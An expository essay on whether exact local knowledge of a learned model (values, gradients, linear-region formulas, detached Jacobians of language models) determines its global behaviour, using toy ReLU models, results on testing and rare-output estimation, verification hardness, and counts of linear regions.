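# Does exact local knowledge of a learned model determine its global behaviour?

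## What local and global mean for a learned model

A learned model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes a list of numbers, the input vector, and returns one or more numbers as output. In an image classifier, the input holds the brightness of every pixel, and the output holds a score for each possible label. In a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the input encodes text, and the output is a probability for each word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers in the function's formula. After training, the weights are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output.

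Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that neural networks, now the dominant kind of learned model, are strange to study. Researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input they choose, and can change any intermediate number precisely. Biologists and physicists have no comparable access to the systems they study. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that it is not obvious how to use this knowledge to predict and control what the whole network does.

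Much of that difficulty lies in getting from local descriptions to global properties. A local description covers what a model does at one input or in a small region around it. A global property is a fact about the model over its whole input domain, such as its largest output or whether any input produces a certain output. Local descriptions take little computation and are often exact, but people tend to want to know global properties before they rely on a model.

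### Values, derivatives and two small models

The simplest local description is a value, f(x), the output at the input x. Next comes the derivative, the rate at which the output changes when the input moves a very small distance. If f has derivative 2 at x = 3, then moving the input from 3 to 3.001 raises the output by about 0.002. A model with many inputs has one such rate for each of them, and for a single output the list of rates is the gradient. With several outputs the rates fill a table, one row per output and one column per input, and this table is the Jacobian. A classifier with 1,000 labels and 150,000 pixel values has a Jacobian of 150 million entries, and in general a different one at every image. The value and the Jacobian at a point x₀ together give a straight-line approximation,

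f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + J(x₀)(x − x₀),

which is good close to x₀ and may be worthless further away.

Many networks get all their corners from the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network only takes weighted sums, adds constants and applies ReLU, so its graph consists of flat pieces, each over a part of the input space called a linear region. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) locates the creases between the pieces at the inputs where some neuron (one weighted sum with its ReLU) switches on or off.

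Two tiny models of this kind are enough to show most of the trouble. Both take a single number between 0 and 10. Model A returns it unchanged:

f(x) = x.

Model B adds a spike:

f(x) = x + 5T(100(x − 7)), where T(t) = ReLU(t + 1) − 2ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1).

The function T is a tent that reaches height 1 at t = 0 and is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. Below t = −1 all its terms are zero. Between −1 and 0 only ReLU(t + 1) is active, so T rises as t + 1. Between 0 and 1 the term −2ReLU(t) is also active, so T falls as 1 − t. Above 1 all three terms are active and cancel, because (t + 1) − 2t + (t − 1) = 0. Replacing t with 100(x − 7) narrows the tent to the interval from 6.99 to 7.01, and the factor 5 raises its height to 5.

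At x = 7, model A returns 7 and model B returns 12. Model B's derivative is 501 on the way up to 12 and −499 on the way down. Outside that gap of width 0.02, the two models have exactly the same values and the same derivative, 1. But model A's largest output is 10 and model B's is 12, so only model B's output ever exceeds 11.

### Four senses of "local"

People who write about learned models use the word "local" in at least four ways.

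Most often, "local" means near a particular input. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation, for a chosen input and radius r, as a simple model that approximates the original with low error on all inputs within distance r of the chosen one. A global explanation does the same over a task-relevant region, such as the inputs on which people mean to use the model. By this definition, model A is a perfect local explanation of model B within distance 1 of x = 3. It is also a perfect global explanation if the task never involves inputs above 6. Nearness to an input is the main subject here, and from now on "local" on its own has this meaning.

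Knowledge can also be local to one component. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers reverse-engineer a network by breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. The parts may be neurons, attention heads (the units of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another), or something less obvious. An account of one part can cover every input, so the paper applies the word "global" to studies of a component across a whole class of decisions.

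Someone can know each part of a model exactly and still not know what the parts add up to. The spike in model B is the sum of three neurons' contributions: 5ReLU(100x − 699), −10ReLU(100x − 700) and 5ReLU(100x − 701). Each is a ramp that anybody can describe exactly for every x, and none has a spike. At x = 10 they contribute 1,505, −3,000 and 1,495, which add up to 0. At x = 7 they contribute 5, 0 and 0, which add up to 5, the peak of the spike.

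Researchers also call a description local when it concerns small changes to the weights while the inputs stay the same. The main example is singular learning theory, which uses a quantity called the local learning coefficient. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) explains this coefficient in terms of the nearby weight settings whose loss (the error that training minimises) is within ε of the minimum. The coefficient measures how fast the volume of those settings shrinks as ε goes to zero.

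Finally, a description may cover only one step of a repeated process. A language model computes probabilities for one token. To write a page, a surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, hundreds of times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress the difference between the model and this larger system, and they expect explanations of the model to fall short where the system around it is complicated. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report a related limit for circuits, the subsets of components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. They report that most current methods find the circuit behind one specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to capture. Even a low error rate per step can make an error likely over a long run. If a program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking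 a bad token at each step, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one.

### One point, many points, every point

How far local knowledge reaches depends first of all on how many inputs it covers.

Knowing a model's value and derivative at one point barely constrains it elsewhere. At x = 3, models A and B both have the value 3 and the derivative 1, and so does the function 3 + sin(x − 3), which never rises above 4. Exact knowledge of a small neighbourhood, say from 2.9 to 3.1, would rule out the sine function but would not distinguish A from B.

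Testing provides knowledge at finitely many points. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input–output pairs from a finite test set. Suppose an inspector draws 1,000 inputs uniformly at random between 0 and 10 and records the exact value and derivative at each. The gap takes up 0.002 of the domain, so the chance that all 1,000 points miss it is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. Roughly one in seven inspectors testing model B would therefore collect data that fit model A perfectly. Only inputs within about 0.002 of 7 produce outputs above 11, so an inspector who watches only for such outputs would see none in 1,000 random tests with probability 0.67.

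Running about 2,300 random tests reduces the chance of missing the gap from 0.135 to 0.01. But the inspector can't calculate how many tests are needed without knowing the gap's width, which the tests have not shown. If the 100 in model B's formula becomes 100,000, the gap shrinks to 0.00002, and 1,000 random points miss it 99.8% of the time.

Language models raise the same problem at much smaller probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a random input triggers a given behaviour. When that probability is well below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no cases, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too rare to measure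 feasibly by plain sampling but can become almost certain to occur eventually under heavy use. A behaviour with probability one in a million has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but should appear about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep drawing text from the original model but repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished texts that look more likely to end in the rare event, as judged from the model's internal representations. They report that this gives more efficient and more reliable estimates than direct sampling. A low estimate still does not prove that the event's probability is zero. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify its absence, and the only exception would be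 a domain small enough to test in full.

Local knowledge can determine the whole model if the inspector knows in advance what kind of function the model is. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) starts with the easiest case, a linear model f(x) = w·x. Its gradient is w at every input, so one gradient reveals the entire model. The paper then proves that for a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons, on the order of h log h queries for values and gradients recover the exact function with high probability, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

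This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The neurons have no added constants, and their weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. Without constants, every crease passes through the origin and each linear region is a cone that extends outwards forever, so there cannot be a narrow spike around 7. Model B uses the constants 699, 700 and 701, so the theorem does not cover it.

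### From the gradient back to the function

Knowledge at every point is a different matter altogether. Suppose someone knows the gradient at every input, and suppose the domain is connected, so that a path inside it joins any two inputs. Then only one number about the function remains unknown. To see why, take an input a, another input b, and a smooth path γ with γ(0) = a and γ(1) = b. The fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path, gives

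f(b) = f(a) + ∫₀¹ ∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t) dt.

The integral adds up the length of each tiny step along a path from a to b, multiplied by the slope in the direction of that step. The total is the function's change between a and b. Two functions with the same gradient everywhere therefore change by the same amount, so they can differ only by a constant, which a single known value determines.

For model B, the walk is short enough to do by hand. The walk starts at x = 0, where the output is 0. A slope of 1 over a distance of 6.99 raises the output to 6.99. A slope of 501 over the next 0.01 raises it by 5.01 to 12, and a slope of −499 over another 0.01 lowers it by 4.99 to 7.01. A slope of 1 over the remaining 2.99 brings it to 10. Someone who skipped the gap and assumed a slope of 1 throughout would also get 10, so they could not detect the mistake from the final output.

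If a function's domain consists of two separate pieces, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 and those from 2 to 3, knowing its derivative everywhere still leaves a separate unknown constant on each piece. Language models come close to this situation because texts are discrete. A path between the vectors that encode two texts passes through vectors that encode no text.

The word "every" also needs qualifying for ReLU networks, which have no derivative at their creases. Model B has none at 6.99, 7 and 7.01. The argument still holds here because the function is continuous and the creases divide the walk into finitely many pieces. Continuity alone would not be enough for arbitrary functions. For example, the Cantor function is continuous and has derivative zero at almost every point between 0 and 1, yet it rises from 0 to 1 over that interval.

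Complete pointwise knowledge of a model, together with its value at one input, determines all of its input–output behaviour. In this sense, exact local knowledge trivially determines global behaviour. Anyone who has the weights already has this knowledge in the form of a procedure for computing the model's value at any input, and its gradient at any input away from a crease.

### Questions that range over all inputs

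The recipe does not answer questions about all inputs at once. These questions are easy for model B because its graph has only four straight pieces, so we can compare the outputs at their ends. Larger networks can have far more pieces even when their formulas are short, and *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows how this can make it hard to find even the graph's maximum steepness.

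The proof starts from a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses such as "p or not q". The task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The proof turns the puzzle into a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1, where each of the 2ⁿ assignments of the variables (about 10¹⁵ for 50 variables) has its own small interval. On that interval, the steepness of the graph is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of clauses the assignment satisfies. Finding the slope at one chosen input is routine, but finding the steepest slope anywhere (the network's Lipschitz constant) would solve the puzzle. The puzzle is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

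Even shallow networks can be hard to analyse when they have many inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) builds on a proof by Froese and colleagues that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network ever gives a positive output, which is almost the same as the question about outputs above 11. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse. But they show that having a network's full formula doesn't make every question about it easy to answer.

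A question can be local and still be hard to answer. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) studies sufficient reasons, which are sets of input features that, at their present values, fix the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. Saying that two features are enough for a prediction is therefore a claim about every input that shares those two features' values. For neural networks, checking such a claim is coNP-complete, roughly as hard as proving that a huge search contains no counterexample. The paper finds that in neural networks and decision trees, selecting features for one input can be harder than the corresponding global task.

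### What to ask of a local-to-global claim

To judge whether a global conclusion follows from local descriptions, we start by establishing whether we know a value, a gradient or a formula, whether it holds at one input, a thousand or all of them, and how accurate it is by what measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the view that people only ever interpret a network at a given precision and under a given measure of precision. For example, as a description of model B, model A has an average error of 0.005 but a worst error of 5.

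Whether exact local knowledge determines a model's global behaviour depends on which class of functions the model belongs to, so we also need to know how that class was established. If B had to be a straight line, its value and slope at x = 3 would determine it everywhere, but if it only had to be continuous, even a million exact test results would not determine its output between the tested inputs.

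A claim about a model's behaviour needs to specify the domain over which it holds. The two models are the same function from 0 to 6, so anything true of one on that interval is true of the other. Sharkey and colleagues have a much wider domain in mind when they define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs".

The effect of confusing the two models depends on which global property is being measured. The average output over the domain is 5 for model A and 5.005 for model B, a difference far smaller than the sampling error of 1,000 random tests, so an inspector who mistakes model B for model A will still report an average that is accurate enough for most purposes. However, the inspector will report the largest output as 10 when it is 12.

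## Exact descriptions at one input, and how many a model needs

A ReLU network follows a single affine formula exactly throughout the linear region around an input. An inspector who has the weights can find both the formula and the region's borders with a short calculation, and so learn more from that input than the network's value and gradient there.

### Reading off the formula of a ReLU network

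*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation. The first step is to run the input through the network and record which units are on, meaning that their ReLU receives a positive number. The next is to delete the units that are off, since they only pass on zeros. The remaining weighted sums and added constants multiply out into one matrix and one constant.

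Take a network with two inputs and three hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂).

At the input (2, 1), the sums inside the ReLUs are 3, 1 and −1, so the first two units are on and the third is off. Deleting the third leaves

(x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂,

which gives 1 at (2, 1), as the network does. In matrix form, the output weights (1, −2, 1) become (1, −2, 0). Multiplying them by the hidden weights, whose rows are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), gives (−1, 3). These two numbers are also the network's gradient at (2, 1).

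The formula stays exact as long as no unit switches. Here that means x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ > x₂, an unbounded wedge opening to the right. At (100, −50), a long way from (2, 1), the formula and the network both give −250. But (1, 2) lies just across the line x₁ = x₂, where the second unit switches off and the third switches on. The formula gives −1 + 6 = 5 there, but the network gives 3 + 1 = 4. The inspector has to repeat the procedure at (1, 2) to get the right formula there, which is 2x₂.

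The same procedure works for deeper networks, one layer at a time. Each unit adds an inequality that specifies which side of its switching point the input is on. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polytope, which Sattelberg and colleagues call the region of validity. Unlike a gradient alone, this description has a stated range, so the inspector knows exactly where it stops being true, though not what the network does beyond that border.

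### A matrix for a language model's output

Language models such as Llama 3 have no linear regions of this kind, because they use smooth functions in place of ReLU and multiply activations by one another. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless writes such a model's output for a given text as a matrix calculation. The text enters the model as one vector per token, called an embedding, and the model turns these into an output vector that determines the probabilities for the next token. Every operation in between can be written as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden runs the model on the text, then holds every A(x) fixed at its value from that run.

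Normalisation divides a vector x by √var(x), a measure of its size, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. If the divisor was 4 during the run, Golden treats it as a constant, so the operation becomes multiplication by ¼.

A gated activation multiplies a number by a gate between 0 and 1, as in Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Golden freezes the gate and lets x vary, so this operation also becomes multiplication by a constant. Llama 3 uses a variant called SwiGLU, which multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. For SwiGLU, he freezes the whole Swish factor.

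In attention, each position in the text receives a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, and the model computes the weights by comparing the positions. The vectors are linear functions of the attention block's input, but the weights are not, so Golden holds the weights fixed.

The weighted sums in these models have no added constants, so once everything else is frozen, the output vector is

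y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ,

with one matrix for each of the k tokens. To compute the matrices, Golden instructs the software that calculates derivatives to treat the frozen quantities as constants (programmers call this "detaching" them) and then asks it for the Jacobian. He calls the result the detached Jacobian. In Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, each embedding has 3,072 entries, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million.

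Golden's first version covers six model families (Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2), up to a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The relative error (the standard deviation of the mismatch divided by that of the output) is about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. A later workshop version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, focuses on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to Qwen 3 14B. With 64-bit numbers, the relative error falls below 10⁻¹³. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as one would expect if the two sides are equal apart from rounding.

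In both versions, Golden writes that the match holds at the given input but not at nearby inputs, and that every new text needs a new computation. For a text of eight tokens, the computation takes about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B. The first version used the phrase "locally linear", but the workshop version describes the models as "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate.

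### What an exact match is worth

An exact match at one input is easy to come by. For any output y and any input x other than zero, the matrix

M = yxᵀ / (xᵀx)

satisfies Mx = y, because the xᵀx cancels. Anyone can write M down without looking inside the model. For the three-unit network at (2, 1), where the output is 1, the recipe gives M = (0.4, 0.2), and indeed 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. The true gradient, (−1, 3), also gives 1. If the first input rises to 2.1, the network's output falls to 0.9, as the gradient predicts. M predicts that it rises to 1.04.

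The tiny reconstruction errors show that Golden's calculation is correct, but they can't show that his matrices explain anything, because M would pass the same test.

Golden's matrices do contain more than M, since he builds them from the model's weights and from the gates and attention weights of an actual run, but it is less clear which of his findings depend on this extra information. He reports that the matrices have extremely low rank, meaning that a few directions in the input and output account for nearly everything they do, and that many of these directions correspond to sensible words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input directions include "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions include "most", Llama 3.2 3B's likeliest next word. But M has rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero output. Its only input direction is x and its only output direction is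 y, so it would also yield the words of the prompt and the predicted word. A better test is to apply the matrices to inputs other than the one that produced them. Golden partly does this when he uses matrices from individual layers to insert a concept into unrelated text.

A single gated activation is enough to show what freezing leaves out. At x = 2 the gate is sigmoid(2) = 0.881, and this is also the detached slope. The true derivative has a second term, because moving x moves the gate as well:

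sigmoid(x) + x·sigmoid(x)·(1 − sigmoid(x)) = 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091.

The table compares three ways of using these slopes with the activation itself.

| | At x = 2 | At x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swish(x) | 1.7616 | 1.8709 |
| Detached slope times x | 1.7616 | 1.8497 |
| Value at 2 plus true derivative times the step from 2 | 1.7616 | 1.8707 |
| True derivative times x | 2.1816 | 2.2906 |

Both the detached slope and the ordinary straight-line approximation are exact at x = 2. At x = 2.1, the detached slope's error is about 95 times as large as the straight-line approximation's, and it underestimates the change in output from x = 2 by about a fifth. At x = −2, the detached slope is 0.119 and the true derivative is −0.091, so the detached slope has the wrong sign.

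The last row of the table gives Golden's comparison. He finds that the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input is far from the model's output. The two need not match, because the ordinary approximation starts from the known value f(x₀) and uses the Jacobian only for the change from there. Golden's comparison shows which matrix to multiply by x to reproduce the output, but the ordinary Jacobian is still the right one for describing what happens near x.

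Freezing a normalisation can cause larger errors. If the input vector doubles, the divisor also doubles and the true output stays the same, but the detached matrix gives an output twice as large. In attention, changing one word can change which other words the model draws on, and frozen weights omit this effect.

None of this happens with ReLU, which also multiplies x by a gate, but one that is always 0 or 1. A small change in x doesn't change the gate unless x crosses zero, so the detached slope equals the true derivative. In a ReLU network without added constants, Golden's recipe therefore gives the same formula as the three-step procedure, and that formula holds over a whole region.

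### How many formulas there could be

Golden suggests that interpreting a language model could become a "difficult but tractable" matter of analysing many linear systems. But this seems unlikely to give complete knowledge of the model, because each text has its own matrices, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ texts of eight tokens.

ReLU networks need fewer descriptions, because all inputs in a region share one formula, but there can still be far too many regions to list. Vaintrob's *On polytopes* gives the simplest example, a single layer that applies ReLU to each of d coordinates. Each combination of positive and negative coordinates is a separate region, so there are 2ᵈ regions, or about 10⁹⁰ when d is 300. But the count depends on the domain. If the coordinates are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative, a single region covers every possible image.

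For networks with one hidden layer, the maximum has been common knowledge among mathematicians since Zaslavsky published a formula in 1975. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use it as their starting point. Each unit switches along a flat boundary (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three), and m such boundaries cut an n-dimensional space into at most

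C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m. With 16 units and 4 inputs, this comes to 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517. Sixteen units have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 on/off patterns, so at least 96% of the patterns never occur. In the three-unit network above, four of the eight patterns never occur away from the borders, because the second and third sums always have opposite signs.

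Depth raises the maximum enormously. Montúfar and colleagues explain this by comparing a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. A layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (|x₁|, |x₂|) lays all four quarters of the plane on top of each other, and whatever the next layer does to the folded sheet then appears four times in the original plane. The simplest case has one input between 0 and 1 and a layer that computes

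t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½).

The function t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. Applying t to its own output gives four pieces, and a third application gives eight. Twenty such layers use 40 units and produce 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million. A network with all 40 units in one layer can produce at most 41. No arrangement of N units can produce more than 2ᴺ regions, since each region needs its own on/off pattern.

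### How many there are in practice

The folding network depends on carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that its regions survive small changes to the weights, so random weights have some chance, possibly tiny, of producing as many regions.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied how many regions typical networks have. They count activation regions, which are sets of inputs with the same on/off pattern. Neighbouring activation regions occasionally have the same formula and merge into one linear region, but the two counts are usually close. For random weights, and under conditions that limit the gradients and the clustering of the added constants, they prove that the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

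(TN)ⁿ / n!

for a network with N neurons, n inputs and N ≥ n, where T is a constant. Depth does not appear in this formula at all.

They also trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. The counts began near N²/2, dipped slightly during training and then recovered. For three layers of 20 neurons, N²/2 is 1,800, while the 60 neurons have about 10¹⁸ conceivable patterns. Training the networks to memorise random data, which should favour more regions, did not change the results much.

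"Surprisingly few" fairly describes the number of regions in a slice of input space, but the full space for MNIST images has 784 dimensions, one per pixel. When a network has no more neurons than inputs, the bound in Hanin and Rolnick's theorem is 2ᴺ, so for the 60-neuron network it permits about 10¹⁸ regions in a unit of the full space. Sattelberg and colleagues found that even simple networks put nearly every MNIST image in its own region, with fewer than 1% sharing one, so a formula that is exact at one image is exact for almost none of the others.

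More recent estimates also fall far below the theoretical limits. In *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph*, Dhayalkar (2025) studies networks of width 128. Going from depth 2 to depth 4 raises the upper bound on the number of regions from 6.6 × 10⁷ to 4.4 × 10¹⁵, but the estimated number rises only from about 4,400 to 7,100.

These are estimates because exact counts are hard to compute. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) collects six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" from the literature and proves that exact counting is #P-hard under all of them. That makes it at least as hard as counting every solution to a logic puzzle, where even finding one solution can be NP-hard. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is NP-hard under most of the definitions.

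### Listing every region

For small networks, an algorithm can find all the regions by moving from one to the next. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, start with the on/off pattern of any input and write down the inequalities that define its region. For each inequality, they solve a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to check whether it forms a wall of the region or is redundant. The neighbouring region across each wall has a pattern that differs in exactly one unit. The algorithm adds new neighbours to a queue and repeats the process for each until the queue is empty.

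Gaines and Bi trained small networks to classify points from three random clusters and ran the search to completion. With 16 units in each hidden layer, they found these average numbers of regions:

| Hidden layers | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,884.87 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5.03 million |

The first entry matches Zaslavsky's formula exactly. The formula gives 6,885 for five inputs, so some of the searches seem to have missed a region, probably because of rounding.

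The largest of these networks has 64 hidden units. For a network with 8 inputs and 128 units, trained on Californian house prices, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million regions, before it finished. They also stopped early on part of an image classifier, although they had already reduced its input to 10 numbers. They have released a software library, relucent, for calculations of this kind.

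A complete list of regions would answer many global questions. For example, the inspector could find the largest output over a bounded domain by solving one linear program per region and taking the largest result, although verification methods try to avoid visiting every region. But faster search algorithms don't reduce the number of regions. A paper by Balestriero and LeCun presents an enumeration method whose running time is linear in the number of regions, and Vaintrob objects that this number is itself exponential in the dimension.

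Gaines and Bi also prove that the average number of neighbours per region is at most twice the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. In their five-input experiments, regions average 9.02 neighbours in the one-layer network and 9.80 in the four-layer network. Someone who examined one region and its walls could therefore hardly tell whether the network had 7,000 regions or 5 million.

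### Whether single regions mean anything

Regions might be good units for explaining a network, even if nobody can list them all. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed them to address problems with two more familiar units, single neurons and directions. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers therefore often study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, but the meaning of a direction can change with its strength. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network's classification changed to cheetah.

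Black and colleagues call a linear region a polytope. Within one polytope, the rest of the network is affine, so a direction always has the same effect. Crossing from one polytope into the next changes the state of one neuron, so neighbouring polytopes usually have similar formulas. Black and colleagues suggest that a meaningful feature corresponds to a group of nearby polytopes, and derive three predictions from this idea.

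They predicted that regions would have a single meaning even where directions have several. When they clustered activations from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, most clusters had one recognisable subject. Clustering only the on/off patterns also produced sensible groups. However, the directions they extracted for comparison also mostly had a single meaning, which weakens the case for switching to polytopes.

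Black and colleagues also expected more walls per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They found this in the trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was small but statistically very clear, and it grew in the later layers. Finally, they expected the network's answer to change where scaling an activation crossed many walls. The walls were densest when they shrank the activation to about half its size, but the answer changed many times when they enlarged it, where there were few walls. They consider this prediction only partly supported, and they write that they are not sure whether polytopes are worth the extra complication.

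Vaintrob is much more negative, arguing in what he calls a slightly ranty post that individual polytopes are, to a first approximation, "a geometric form of noise". He gives the example of drawing a sine curve by picking random points on it and joining them with straight lines. The exact length of each line depends on the random choice of points and carries almost no information about the sine function. Similarly, a ReLU network has to approximate a smooth function with straight pieces, and another training run would put the boundaries between them elsewhere.

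Vaintrob thinks the density of regions is informative, because a function needs more pieces where it curves more. A straight piece of length h that joins two points on a curve misses it by at most about h²|f″|/8, where f″ is the second derivative. To keep the error below 0.001, the pieces can be about 0.28 long where |f″| = 0.1, but only 0.09 long where |f″| = 1. Humayun and colleagues found that regions crowd around the training examples early in training and around the boundaries between classes later. Vaintrob interprets this finding as a measurement of where the function bends. The same interpretation fits Black and colleagues' result about walls between classes.

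Sattelberg and colleagues provide some evidence that a network can keep most of its accuracy with far fewer local formulas than it has. They took the local formulas from MNIST images, clustered similar ones and used one formula for each cluster. With only 10 clusters for each of the 10 outputs, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 92.3% for a simple network and from 99.1% to 96.6% for a much larger Inception network. A ResNet's accuracy fell further, from 98.9% to 81.7%, so the redundancy varies between networks. They add that the method cannot yet be used to simplify networks.

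But accuracy is an average, and someone who dismissed model B's narrow spike as noise would still be wrong about the model's maximum. Vaintrob's argument is convincing for questions about a network's typical behaviour, but it doesn't justify ignoring single regions when the question is about the worst case.

The post also started an argument about tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum plays the role of addition and adding plays the role of multiplication. A polynomial in this arithmetic is a maximum of affine functions, and every ReLU network is a difference of two such maxima. The three-unit network, for example, equals

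max(0, x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, 2x₂) − max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂).

Vaintrob dismisses using tropical geometry to understand trained networks as a "type mismatch". He argues that algebraic geometry handles long chains of composed functions badly, especially approximate ones, and that its exact quantities lose their meaning when the pieces are random. He can't think of a case where it would help to know that a polynomial has degree "approximately 5". He also considers ReLU incidental to machine learning, since other activation functions work as well or better.

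One commenter who favours tropical geometry replied that this was overconfident. They argued that maxima of affine functions are easier to analyse than general piecewise-linear functions, so splitting a network into two of them could be useful. They added that piecewise-linear functions arise naturally as solutions to optimisation problems, and that people could have raised the same objection to singularity theory before singular learning theory used it. Another commenter, David Holmes, agreed that "degree approximately 5" sounds unnatural but thought it reasonable for people who already know the field to look for applications. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) is one such attempt. It translates the regions of a ReLU network into the objects of toric geometry, a neighbouring branch of algebraic geometry.

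Vaintrob said that a nontrivial prediction or idea from tropical geometry could change his mind. None of the replies gave one for trained networks, though Holmes pointed to applications in linear programming. He also suggested recording how much the slope changes at each wall, along with the wall's location. This would fix a weakness of counting regions. Model B's slope changes by 500, −1,000 and 500 at its three creases. Adding the term 0.000001·ReLU(x − 3) would create a fourth crease that counts as much as the others but changes the output by at most 0.000007.

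## Which kinds of function are fixed by their behaviour near one point

Models A and B agree near x = 3, but only model B has a spike at 7. Model B's graph has corners, but a function can leave a straight line this abruptly without them, even if it is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order. This is impossible for analytic functions, a stricter class that includes many modern language models.

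### Smooth functions

Consider the function

h(x) = exp(−1/x²) for x > 0, and h(x) = 0 for x ≤ 0.

To the right of zero, h rises extremely slowly at first. It is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at x = 0.1, 0.02 at x = 0.5 and 0.37 at x = 1. Each of its derivatives there is exp(−1/x²) times a polynomial in 1/x. As x shrinks, the exponential falls faster than any power of 1/x grows, so every derivative tends to zero and the two halves of h join smoothly. Every derivative of h at zero is therefore zero, as it is for the constant function 0, so knowing them all would not distinguish the two functions. Knowing h exactly at every negative number would not help either, because both functions are zero there.

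Multiplying two copies of h gives a bump. The function e²·h(1 + t)·h(1 − t) has height 1 at t = 0 and is exactly zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. We can put it in place of the tent in model B:

f(x) = x + 5e²·h(1 + t)·h(1 − t), with t = 100(x − 7).

This version has no corners, but it still equals 12 at x = 7 and still equals x exactly outside the interval from 6.99 to 7.01.

Smoothness does not limit which derivatives a function can have at one point. By Borel's lemma, for any infinite list of numbers there is a smooth function with those numbers as its successive derivatives at zero.

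### Analytic functions

The straight-line approximation from a value and a derivative is the start of a longer formula, the Taylor series of f at c:

f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + f″(c)(x − c)²/2 + f‴(c)(x − c)³/6 + …

A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point of its domain. The function h is not analytic, because its Taylor series at zero is 0 + 0 + 0 + … but h is positive immediately to the right of zero.

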